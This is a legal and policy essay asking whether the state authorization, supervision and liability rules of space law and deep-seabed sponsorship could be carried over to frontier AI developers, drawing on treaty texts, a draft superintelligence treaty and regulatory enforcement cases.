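# Whether state authorization and supervision on the space and seabed model fits frontier AI developers

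## How states answer for private operators in space and on the seabed

Outer space and the deep ocean floor belong to no country, and private companies work in both. Two treaties, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, govern those companies through states. A state that joins must decide which companies connected with it may operate, supervise them, and, under certain conditions, pay for the damage they cause. Whether a similar arrangement would suit the companies that train the most capable AI systems depends first on what the arrangement contains. Lawyers still dispute parts of it, even for space, where it has been in force for more than half a century.

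### The ordinary rule

A treaty binds the states that accept it, while a company is created by domestic law and owes most of its duties under it. Before one state can complain that another has broken a treaty, it has to point to conduct that legally counts as the other state's own. Under the rule of attribution, the conduct of private people and companies does not count by default. A government does not answer for a chemical firm merely because the firm is registered and pays taxes in its country.

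However, a company's conduct counts as the state's when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, which requires a real link between the company's act and the government. It also counts as the state's if the government later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

Ordinary business seldom falls under either exception. A firm that raises its own capital and launches its own satellites isn't acting on a state's instructions, and few governments would accept a private firm's accident as their own act. A treaty that only contains promises about what states themselves will do would therefore not cover the firm. To cover it, the treaty must expressly link the state to the firm's conduct. It can make the state responsible for the firm's activity itself, as if the government had carried it out. Or it can leave the rule of attribution unchanged and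 give the state a separate duty to make the firm comply, so that the state is in breach only if it fails to do enough to secure compliance. The Outer Space Treaty is usually read as making the state responsible for the activity itself, while the Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the state a separate duty.

### Space: Article VI

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which is three sentences long, makes states internationally responsible for the activities of their private operators in space (United Nations, 2002).

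Under the first sentence, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. States must also ensure that these activities comply with the rest of the treaty. For example, the treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and weapons tests on the Moon, and it requires a state to consult others before an experiment that could interfere harmfully with their work.

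The second sentence covers only private operators, whose activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". Authorization is permission the operator must have before it begins. Continuing supervision means the state must monitor and correct the operator for as long as the activity lasts. The article sets no licence conditions or inspection timetable, so each state supplies these in its own law. It also does not define "appropriate", which causes problems when an activity has ties to several countries.

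Under the third sentence, when an international organization operates in space, both the organization and those of its members that are parties to the treaty are responsible for compliance. A group of states therefore cannot avoid the duty by acting through a joint agency.

The space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson traces this text to the Soviet draft of the treaty in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). The Soviet Union had at first wanted to ban private space activity. The United States had no comparable clause in its draft and accepted the Soviet one with a single change, from "non-governmental bodies corporate" to "non-governmental entities". Two Soviet jurists, Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov, later explained the reasoning behind the clause: a country could let private companies into space, but international dealings about space should be between states, and the state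 would answer for whatever its companies did.

That explanation supports the traditional reading, in which "national activities" covers everything a state's nationals do in space. Nelson finds that state practice fits this reading too. A minority of scholars disagree. Curtis Schmeichel argued in 2010 that the phrase means activities of the nation, those already attributable to the state under the ordinary rule. Steven Bartz added that the word "national" appears in the first sentence but not the second. On their view, a state has only the procedural duties to authorize and supervise a purely private venture, not the duty to assure that it conforms with the treaty. UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space affairs, summarizes the principle in almost the same words as the treaty, so its summary does not settle the disagreement.

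Under the minority reading, purely private activity might not have to conform to the treaty at all. That would be a large gap, because commercial providers now account for 70 per cent of launches, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Nelson thinks the gap would be smaller in practice. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and a state that overlooks a forbidden activity can be accused of failing to supervise. Authorization and supervision might even link the state to the company closely enough to make the company's conduct attributable to the state under the ordinary rule.

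This argument is persuasive when a state is careless or complicit, but less so when a state licenses a harmless project, supervises it properly, and is deceived. Under the traditional reading, that state is still responsible for what the company did because the activity was national, though under the minority reading it may have done everything the treaty required. Anyone who proposes copying Article VI for another industry would have to choose between these two results, since the wording alone has not settled which reading is correct in almost sixty years.

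Responsibility under Article VI is also separate from the duty to pay compensation. Article VII and the 1972 Liability Convention place that duty on the "launching State", meaning a state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. The launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if it was not at fault. It may not be the state that supervises the operator. If a satellite company in one country buys a launch from a site in another, the country with the site becomes liable for damage the satellite causes, even though it may have no part in overseeing the satellite's daily operation.

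### The seabed: sponsorship and contract

Unlike outer space, the seabed beyond the limits of national jurisdiction, known as the Area, has an international body with power over operators. Under Article 137 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and all rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole. The International Seabed Authority, whose members include every party to the Convention, acts on mankind's behalf. Under Article 153, the Authority organizes and controls mining in the Area.

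A private company that wants to explore for minerals needs separate permissions from a state and from the Authority. The company must have the nationality of a party to the Convention, or be effectively controlled by such a state or its nationals, and that state must agree to sponsor it. Under Annex III, Article 4, if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. To get the Authority's permission, the company submits a plan of work and evidence of its finances and technical capacity. It also undertakes to accept the Authority's rules as enforceable against it and the Authority's control over its activities. A commission of legal and technical experts reviews the plan, and the Authority's Council votes on it. If the Council approves, the plan becomes a contract between the company and the Authority. The contract gives the company an exclusive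 right to a defined stretch of seabed and some security of tenure, because the Authority may suspend or end the contract only on grounds set out in the Convention.

A seabed contractor has its own obligations to an international body that can inspect its installations. Article VI does not put satellite operators in a comparable position.

The sponsoring state has a duty in addition to the contract. Under Article 139, states have "the responsibility to ensure" that activities in the Area conform to the Convention, including those of companies that have their nationality or that they effectively control. Under Article 153(4), they must assist the Authority by taking all measures necessary to secure compliance. Annex III, Article 4(4) requires sponsoring states to ensure "within their legal systems" that contractors keep to their contracts. A state is not liable for its contractor's failures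 if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance.

It was unclear what these phrases required of governments until 2011, when the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) issued an advisory opinion at the request of the Authority's Council, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. The judges held unanimously that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence, that this duty applies equally to developed and developing states, and that the state is liable only for damage caused by its own failure.

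In its opinion, the Chamber explains that sponsorship exists because the Convention binds only states, while contractors are subject to domestic law. The Convention therefore reaches companies by giving states obligations that they can fulfil only by using their power over companies of their nationality and under their control. Sponsorship also requires a deliberate decision by the state, in addition to nationality and control, and no state has to sponsor anyone.

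The Chamber read the duty "to ensure" as a duty of due diligence. In the words of ITLOS, the state has "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" to obtain compliance, and it can meet that duty even if the contractor breaks the rules. The Chamber took this middle course because it thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by every person under its jurisdiction, but also thought it unsatisfactory to fall back on the ordinary rule and let the state disclaim responsibility for private conduct.

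The word "responsibility" can mean different things in the two treaties. The Chamber compared the English text of the Convention with the other language versions and concluded that in Article 139 the word means an obligation. In the general law of state responsibility, it means the legal consequences of a breach. On the traditional reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the state answers for the company's conduct itself, which is closer to a guarantee than to the seabed regime's duty to try hard.

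The opinion also set out some of what a state must do to supervise a contractor. According to the tribunal's summary at the time, ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), the state must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures and keep them in force for as long as the contract runs. A private agreement with the contractor does not discharge this duty. The measures may include mechanisms for actively supervising the contractor. On protection of the marine environment, national law cannot be less strict than the Authority's rules.

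The sponsorship rules are detailed, but nearly all experience with them comes from exploration rather than commercial extraction, where the larger damage would occur. *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining* (Pecoraro and Shah, 2026) reports that by November 2025 the Authority had granted 31 exploration contracts to 22 contractors, covering about 1.5 million square kilometres. It was still working on the rules for commercial extraction. The system also depends on states choosing to join. The Convention came into force only in 1994, with a companion agreement that weakened its seabed provisions after industrialized states objected, and the United States has never ratified it.

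### Five components

The space and seabed regimes share five components, though the details differ. The first is a link to a state, meaning some fact about the operator or its activity that determines which government must answer for it. The second is prior authorization, without which the operator may not start, and the third is continuing supervision once it has. The fourth is a common standard of care, against which other states can judge whether the supervising state has done enough. The fifth is liability, a rule for when the state itself must pay.

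| Component | Outer space | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a state | The "appropriate" state, which the treaty does not define; for compensation, the launching state | Nationality, and also effective control where another state or its nationals hold it |
| Prior authorization | By the state alone | Sponsorship by the state and a contract with the Authority |
| Continuing supervision | By the state, through its national law | By the Authority, with the sponsoring state bound to assist |
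| Common standard of care | None in Article VI beyond conformity with the treaty | Due diligence: laws and measures reasonably appropriate to secure compliance |
| Liability | Launching state pays without proof of fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight | State pays only where its own failure caused the damage |

Neither regime has all five at full strength. Space law has stronger liability but almost no rules on how carefully a state must supervise, while seabed law has a developed standard of care but requires no payment from a state that meets it. This makes some sense, because a state that must pay whenever debris from its launches hits a house has a reason to be careful even if no treaty defines care, whereas making a state pay only for its own failings requires a definition of failing. A proposal that takes strict liability from space law and the due diligence standard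 from seabed law would combine elements that none of these treaties combines, so experience with either regime would be only partial evidence of how the proposal would work.

Some lawyers would narrow the difference by interpretation. In an exchange beneath Nelson's article on Völkerrechtsblog, the legal scholar Márquez Carrasco proposed reading the second sentence of Article VI as a due diligence duty, which states would meet by requiring diligence of companies in turn. Nelson thought this might well reconcile the rival readings, though he doubted that it resolved every difference between them. It remains a suggestion, and no court has interpreted Article VI as fully as the Chamber interpreted sponsorship.

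### Frontier developers and training runs

States might apply the same system of authorization and supervision to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A training run is the computation that produces a model. It lasts weeks or months on many thousands of chips, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations the chips perform. Because the run has a beginning and an end and needs equipment on an industrial scale, it is the nearest thing in AI to a launch or a mining operation, and the natural candidate for a licence. The resemblance weakens after training, because the product is a file that the developer can copy and use in many countries at once, on far fewer chips than training required.

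That reach across borders is the main reason to want a state to answer for developers. People whom a model harms in another country have little power over the company that trained it. Their own government may be able to ban the product, but it cannot send inspectors into the developer's offices or stop the next training run. The developer's home state, where it is incorporated and headquartered, can do both. If the home state owed a duty to other states, they could complain to a government with the power to act. A second reason is that a government that restrains its own developers will want to know that rival governments are restraining theirs, and a company cannot give that assurance on behalf of its competitors or its country. Third, the damage from a large enough accident could exceed what any company is able to pay, and a state can pay more.

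However, a government that accepts the duty takes on a risk that private shareholders created and profit from, and it may have no means of judging that risk. States accepted a similar risk for space when there was little private activity there and governments did most of the launching.

The legal link would also serve a different purpose for AI. Rockets and mining vessels operate where no state is sovereign, so without a special link there might be no government with a clear duty to control them. An AI developer is incorporated under some country's law and trains its models on chips in some country's territory. The governments concerned already have the authority to license the training, inspect it or shut it down. Under the ordinary rule, however, they are not responsible to other states for everything the company does, and a treaty on the space or seabed model would have to make them responsible.

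## What the treaty texts would have to say for AI developers

### The case for the analogy

In a blog post reported by Quartz, Verity Harding, a Cambridge fellow and DeepMind researcher, proposed the Outer Space Treaty as a guide for AI diplomacy. Her reasons were political. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the treaty during the Cold War, which she considered at least as dangerous a time as the present. They kept it short and limited it to points they could agree on, so the basic rules were in place before anyone landed on the Moon. AI diplomacy had been less successful, with the United States blocking a 2018 attempt by Canada and France to set up an international AI regulator with G7 backing.

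Harding's argument gives rival powers a good reason to try for a short treaty early, but it has little bearing on whether Article VI would suit AI companies. Quartz cited the Outer Space Treaty's ban on military bases on celestial bodies as an example of its firmness. That ban restrains governments' own conduct, so it doesn't need to link governments to companies. Article VI does link them, but is far less precise. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that fixed rules for AI would probably be wrong or go out of date, so a treaty would need a body able to change them. He added that businesses already used AI widely, unlike rockets in the 1960s.

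In a grant application on Manifund, a website where people seek money for projects, a practising lawyer argues that space is the only field in which private companies have created worldwide risks without a clear territorial sovereign over them, and in which the harm falls on people who had no say. The lawyer sees the same structure in frontier AI, and considers aviation, nuclear power and medicines poorer comparisons because their physical assets are under clear national jurisdiction. A funding request carries little authority, but the claim is specific enough to check against the treaties. Frontier AI does resemble space in exposing people who had no say to harm, but it does not lack a clear territorial sovereign.

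### A sovereign is already there

Brian Egan, then the legal adviser to the US State Department, recalled in *The Next Fifty Years of the Outer Space Treaty* (2016) that when space flight began, lawyers did not know whether a country's sovereignty extended into space, whether a state could claim the Moon, or which state would answer for an object in orbit. The treaty's negotiators had to answer these questions because a satellite passes over many countries and is inside none of them. They barred territorial claims and left each object under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it. The negotiators of the seabed regime faced a similar gap in the law.

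AI developers and their chips, by contrast, are already under governments that can control them, so AI belongs with nuclear power under the test in the Manifund application. The applicant's job advising companies on the European Union's AI Act also supports this conclusion, because the Act already binds AI developers selling there.

A government has a general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but beyond that it has no duty to them to use its powers over developers in any particular way. An AI treaty would have to require governments to use those powers.

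No state has to sponsor a seabed contractor, and a state that sponsors nobody has no duties under the sponsorship rules. This leaves no gap, because a company cannot get a contract without a sponsor. If an AI treaty likewise placed duties only on states that chose to license developers, a government could avoid them by licensing nobody and letting its developers carry on. The treaty would therefore have to bind every state with power over a developer and require each of them to forbid training without a licence. It would also have to address overlaps, since several states may have such power over the same training run.

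### What a treaty body could withhold

A seabed company accepts inspection and many rules because in return it gets an exclusive, internationally recognized right to mine, which it cannot get elsewhere. Space companies also depend on official permission, though mostly from governments. They need launch licences and radio frequencies. In a law-journal article on US space licensing, John Goehring describes how the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, allocates frequencies and the high-orbit positions that many communications satellites use.

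A frontier developer buys chips and electricity from private suppliers, hires its own staff and collects its own data. An international agency has nothing to add to these, so its licence would be purely a burden, and a developer would accept one only because its government insisted.

It might be possible to give an agency the power to withhold chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the most detailed proposal for doing so. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. Under the draft, only member states may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A new International Superintelligence Agency would track chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Sales between members would normally go ahead, while sales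 to outsiders would carry a "presumption of denial". Any factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The controls would apply to much more than the largest data centres. The draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, members would have to find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would also have to give the agency 14 days' notice before transferring chips.

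This would give the agency leverage, but only if the countries that make the chips and chipmaking machines joined at the start. It would also be harder to win support for than seabed mining rights, which gave companies legal security they had lacked, because chip owners would lose a freedom they already have. Proposals to certify whole jurisdictions and restrict trade with those that fail rely on similar leverage.

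### Where the activity starts and stops

In the Liability Convention, "space object" includes an object's component parts, its launch vehicle and the vehicle's parts. In the Convention on the Law of the Sea, "activities in the Area" means exploring for and exploiting the Area's resources. It is easy to tell whether a company has put a satellite into orbit or a mining machine on the seabed, and disputes over the two phrases concern borderline cases. The Seabed Disputes Chamber decided, for instance, that lifting minerals to the surface counts as an activity in the Area, while carrying them to shore generally does not.

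AI work has no such natural boundary. The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) gives eight examples of activities in an AI system's life, from planning and data collection through development and testing to release, operation and retirement. The drafters deliberately left the list open. They noted that the activities often repeat, need not follow in order, and may all start again when someone changes the system substantially.

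A licence for the training run would cover the stage that needs the most equipment. However, the developer can use the finished model internally before releasing it, and an accident at that stage can harm outsiders too. A licence for release would come too late for such an accident. Copying also makes a released model harder to supervise than a satellite, which remains one object on one state's register. A model can become thousands of copies, some of them altered and many held by people unknown to the licensing state.

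The If Anyone Builds It draft defines training broadly, which makes it harder to escape the rules by splitting work into stages. A training run is any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. That includes fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which has a lower limit. But the definitions cover only changes to the parameters, so a developer could still make an existing model more capable with better instructions or software tools without starting a training run.

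### How much Article VI requires

The United States has already argued at length over the words an AI treaty would most likely borrow. In 2014 an American company, Bigelow Aerospace, asked the government to review its plan for a crewed lunar habitat expected to last twenty years. US law provided licences for launching rockets, sending radio signals and photographing the Earth, but none for running a base on the Moon. As Egan explained two years later, the State Department advised that the United States could not authorize the launch at that time. The government had no way to ensure that the company would comply with the treaty once on the Moon, although the treaty did not forbid the habitat itself. Officials could approve or refuse the cargo, but had no mechanism for attaching conditions to an approval.

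A smaller mission, by the company Moon Express, passed in 2016. The company planned to land a craft whose batteries would last two weeks at most, and the State Department thought that only the treaty's rule against harmful contamination was likely to matter. Moon Express promised in writing to follow the international guidelines on contamination, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, could enforce the promise. Egan considered that sufficient. He reads "continuing supervision" as a legal link between government and operator strong enough to ensure that the activity conforms to the treaty, and he thinks the amount of supervision needed depends on which of the treaty's rules are relevant to the activity.

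Laura Montgomery, an FAA lawyer until that year, replied on her blog, Ground Based Space Matters, in a post titled *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies*. She argued that Article VI leaves three terms for each country to define. "Authorization" can be a licence, a registration, a waiver or even an exemption. "Continuing supervision" can mean daily oversight, a yearly inspection or a visit after an accident. Most importantly, "activities" need not mean all activities. If Congress sees no reason to license someone who plays the harp in orbit, she wrote, the harpist needs no licence and the United States still complies with the treaty.

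Goehring answered that a duty with so much discretion would be no duty. In his view, states may choose how they authorize and supervise, but not whether they do so. He has the better argument about what states owe each other. Article VI covers the activities of non-governmental entities and exempts none. Montgomery took the drafting history to show a concern with who would pay for damage. But the next article deals with compensation, so Article VI would add little if that were its whole purpose. Paul Dembling, a member of the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, wrote in 1967 that it would prohibit purely private, unregulated activity in space. Practice has varied, however, with the United Kingdom and France passing laws that regulate all space activities and the US Congress regulating only particular ones.

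Montgomery's argument about domestic law is harder to answer. *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (Montgomery 2018) relies on *Medellín v. Texas*, a 2008 case in which the US Supreme Court held that some treaty promises have no domestic force until Congress passes a law to carry them out. She reads Article VI's statement that private activities "shall require" authorization as a promise of future action, which calls for policy choices that belong to Congress. On her account, the FAA therefore cannot keep a company out of space merely because nobody has authorized what it plans to do there. A state can thus owe other countries a duty to license an activity that its own regulators have no power to stop.

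The same words would be even looser in an AI treaty. A government could count a one-page notification as authorization and an annual questionnaire as continuing supervision, and it could decide that fine-tuning and internal use required neither. Other governments would object, but the text would not settle the dispute. In a country with a rule like the one in *Medellín*, developers could also lawfully train without a licence until the legislature acted. A witness before the US Senate Commerce Committee argued that a licensing system for new space activities could satisfy the Outer Space Treaty and still leave companies free to innovate. Tighter wording in an AI treaty could therefore make governments' obligations clear without requiring heavy regulation.

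### Private developers in the Council of Europe convention

Treaty texts on AI treat private developers in very different ways. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must apply it in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, a scope close to that of the ordinary rule of attribution. For all other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it announces its choice in a declaration that it may change at any time.

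The declarations made so far differ. According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, which it does not specify. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. A company that trained a model in Europe but neither used nor offered it there would seem to fall outside the EU's declaration.

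The Council of Europe's AI convention would not cover most of what a frontier developer does before release. It does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Parties may also rely on existing measures, and under the explanatory report these can include non-binding guidance. None of these provisions resembles a duty to authorize training runs.

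Before the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova traces the convention's treatment of the two groups to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

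Even this modest convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, reported in late September that the convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

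Portfolio drew on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments show their support for regulation based on human rights. Before they ratify, signatories have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but this does not oblige them to regulate their companies. The convention's flexibility probably made it easier to sign but has done little to advance the steps after signing, with only one ratification in two years.

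### Private developers in the superintelligence draft

The If Anyone Builds It draft leaves governments almost no choice in how they regulate private developers. Each party promises not to carry out training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. For a planned run between 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and those limits, the state must notify the agency beforehand, hand over the training code and allow supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond or ask for more time within 30 days, the run may begin. The agency can monitor it, demand copies of the model at intermediate stages and order a pause. Runs smaller than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no approval.

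The state and an international agency thus share control, as on the seabed, but under the draft the state reports the run and the company has no contract of its own with the agency. The draft also partly addresses Montgomery's point about domestic law, because every member must set up or empower a national agency to enforce the restrictions on research and must change its statutes so that the agency can impose penalties. None of the fifteen articles deals with compensation. The remedies are extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, "Protective Actions" that may include military strikes on data centres, even in states that never joined.

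The draft describes itself as illustrative and its numbers as guesses, and it acknowledges limited expertise in international law. A more basic problem with borrowing from it is that it was written to stop frontier development, while the space and seabed treaties are meant to let an activity go ahead under supervision. A treaty that allows development has to settle whether one government's approval is enough when a developer has its headquarters in one country and its chips in another. A ban doesn't raise that question, because both governments can enforce it without getting in each other's way.

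### A model clause

A clause for AI could take authorization and continuing supervision from Article VI, the duty to ensure compliance from the seabed regime, and the direct prohibition from the superintelligence draft. In the following version, italics mark the words governments would contest.

> Each Party shall by law prohibit every developer *within its jurisdiction* from beginning a *covered training run* without that Party's *authorization*. It shall maintain *continuing supervision* of the training and of the developer's *internal use*, release and *copying* of the model, with power to inspect and halt these activities. It shall *ensure* that they conform to this Treaty.

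| Contested words | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| within its jurisdiction | Developers incorporated in the country | Also foreign developers that use chips there |
| covered training run | A single run above a FLOP limit | Also later training and linked smaller runs |
| authorization | Registration on request | A decision on the risks, with conditions |
| continuing supervision | Periodic reports, with inspection after an accident | Inspectors with permanent access |
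| internal use | Tests before release | Any work the model does inside the company |
| copying | Copies that the developer makes | Also copies that others make after release |
| ensure | Due diligence | Responsibility for the result |

The words "by law" oblige the state to give its regulators the necessary power, and the prohibition prevents a government from avoiding its duty by never issuing a licence. An annex could define a covered training run, so the parties could change the FLOP limit without amending the treaty. They would still have to agree on who may change it and by what majority.

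"Copying" is harder to settle through drafting. If the term is read narrowly, the clause stops covering a model as soon as the developer publishes the file. If it is read broadly, a state promises to supervise people all over the world whom it cannot reach, and no careful government would agree to that. The parties could avoid this choice only by also requiring authorization to publish a model's file.

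The word "ensure" leaves open whether a careful government has broken its promise if a developer deceives it. The seabed duty and the traditional reading of Article VI differ on this point. Governments would also ask for provisions the clause omits, above all a national security exception like the one in the Council of Europe convention. Because the same model can serve commercial customers and an army, a broad exception could remove many of the most capable models from supervision.

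## What a supervising state can observe: launches, mining sites and training runs

A licence protects other countries only if the licensing state can find out whether the operator keeps to its terms. This isn't always simple for rockets and mining ships, and regulators of space and the seabed have missed things that happened on missions they had reviewed. An AI training run is only arithmetic inside a building, but outsiders can see a good deal of the equipment behind it.

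### Rockets and their payloads

An orbital launch is bright, loud and easy for other governments to detect, but its payload can escape notice. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American companies' satellites because they use radio, refused to let the Californian start-up Swarm Technologies launch four satellites about ten centimetres across. The FCC thought they were too small to be tracked by the US Space Surveillance Network, which catalogues objects in orbit. Swarm launched them on an Indian government rocket the next month anyway. *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) reports that the company admitted the launch only after the FCC discovered it. The investigation then found other unlicensed tests, some with weather balloons.

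The Indian rocket had been in plain view, but the FCC had not connected the fact that it was carrying Swarm's satellites with the fact that Swarm had no licence for them. The FCC responded by putting the check at launch, which every satellite has to go through. Its notice to the industry, quoted in *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch*, advised launch providers to be ready to take unauthorized spacecraft off their rockets. By the end of 2018 the launch broker Spaceflight had sealed one customer's satellite inside its dispenser, where it would stay until it burned up, because the customer could not show an adequate licence.

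Swarm paid a $900,000 penalty and had to report its planned launches in advance. FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly wrote that the sum was probably too small to deter anyone, though the bad press might (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). Within weeks, Swarm raised $25 million in a funding round that depended on the satellites it had launched illegally. When penalties are that small, deterrence depends heavily on the chance of getting caught.

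The Israeli lander Beresheet shows the same weakness in a mission that a regulator had reviewed. Its non-profit operator, SpaceIL, applied to the FAA, the American launch regulator, for a payload review in February 2018 and received the decision that July. The lander left the United States in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon in April. It carried a small archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, whose founder revealed in August that the archive also contained tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)*, in The Space Review, recounts that the foundation added them at the last minute and told neither SpaceIL nor the company that built the spacecraft, which its founder explained by saying that space agencies dislike late changes.

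It isn't clear that sending the tardigrades broke any rule. Under the international guidelines on contamination, a one-way mission to the Moon needs only documentation, and *No Tardigrades Here*, on Laura Montgomery's blog, argued that Congress had given the FAA power over launches and re-entries but not over what a payload does afterwards. The FAA never had the chance to decide, because the cargo list it reviewed was incomplete. According to The Space Review, both the United States and Israel are answerable for the mission under Article VI. On that view, both governments were responsible for cargo that even the operator did not know about. They learned of it because the person who added it told a magazine.

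A state can observe an object better once it is in orbit, provided the object is large enough to track. The FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities* describes how the broadcaster DISH had promised to retire a satellite at least 300 kilometres above the ring of high orbits used for communications. The satellite ran short of fuel and ended up only 122 kilometres above it. Other countries can measure a satellite's height themselves, but not its fuel, which even DISH knew only approximately. The FCC learned of the shortage from DISH. A government supervising satellites therefore has independent evidence of where they are, but depends on the operator for much of its information about what is inside them.

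### A mining test on the deep seabed

In September 2022 Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a Metals Company subsidiary sponsored by the island state of Nauru, began testing a prototype mining vehicle on the floor of the Pacific. The vehicle gathered mineral nodules, and a long pipe called a riser lifted them to a converted drillship, the *Hidden Gem*. The International Seabed Authority published an unusually full account of how it supervised the test, and that account is a good guide to what a supervisor with inspectors and a contract can learn.

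Authorization was slow and careful. The International Seabed Authority's *Chronology of activities in 2021 to 2023* (2023) shows that NORI submitted its environmental impact statement in July 2021, revised it after a public consultation, and answered several rounds of questions before the Authority's experts cleared it in September 2022. When NORI asked during the test to add two activities, the Secretary-General replied that he had no power to approve changes. The test had to stay within the original plan, under which the vehicle would travel about 82 kilometres and directly disturb half a square kilometre of seabed.

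Checking that it did so was harder. Until recently the International Seabed Authority relied mainly on contractors' annual reports and periodic reviews. Its *CARMU Inspection Report 01/2023* (2023) lists three staff visits for this test, all in port. One inspector boarded the research ship in San Diego in July, two boarded the *Hidden Gem* in Mexico in August, and three inspected it again in November, after the test. Nobody from the Authority was on board while the vehicle was working.

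In November the inspectors climbed into the ship's tanks and took two kilograms of nodules as samples. They relied on the ship's master for the total, 3,200 tons. NORI presented the vehicle's track across the seabed and provided daily reports signed by the ship's officers and its own representative. No scientist was there to answer questions about environmental monitoring, and NORI answered them by email in January. The inspectors found no breach, but noted that they had seen no document showing whether NORI had completed all the work it had promised to do before the test.

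The inspectors also missed the one thing that went wrong, a spill on 12 October. As the crew started the airlift that draws water and nodules up the riser, a surge overwhelmed the separator at the top, and water full of sediment spilled into the sea on and off for eight hours. The inspectors could not have watched the system run during their August visit because the compressors that power the airlift had not yet been installed. The Authority heard about the spill sixteen days later, first by word of mouth and then in a letter it had asked for.

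NORI put the spill at 48 to 72 cubic metres, with about 50 grams of sediment per litre, which works out to 2.4 to 3.6 tonnes. Nobody could check these figures. The International Seabed Authority's *CARMU Investigation Report 01/2023* (2023) records that the crew took no water samples while the surface cleared and no photographs as the plume dispersed, and that the instruments on board gave no accurate flow rate. The outside consultant did not know how NORI had arrived at its numbers, so he modelled 27 plausible versions of the spill to cover the uncertainty. Five other scientists reviewed his work and all agreed that the spill had done no serious harm, but they remarked on how little had been measured at the time.

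The conclusion about harm looks sound, since the spill was small in every account, but the episode is less reassuring about supervision. Contractors must promptly report any incident that causes or threatens serious harm, and whether that duty applied depended on NORI's own assessment, which was that the spill did neither. The Authority told NORI that it could reasonably have reported the spill within one or two days, but found no breach. Outsiders saw the discharge only because someone secretly filmed it, and the Deep Sea Mining Campaign's *Scientists and Undercover Video Shine Light on Unsustainable Deep Sea Mining Practices* made the footage public.

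Richards (2025) argues in *Who Polices the Abyss?* that satellites can follow a ship but cannot show what it is doing 4,000 metres below, and that contractors know far more about their work than regulators ever will. The collector test supports his argument. He also claims that the Authority cannot board vessels, which is too strong. Its inspectors boarded two, though in port, by arrangement and at NORI's expense.

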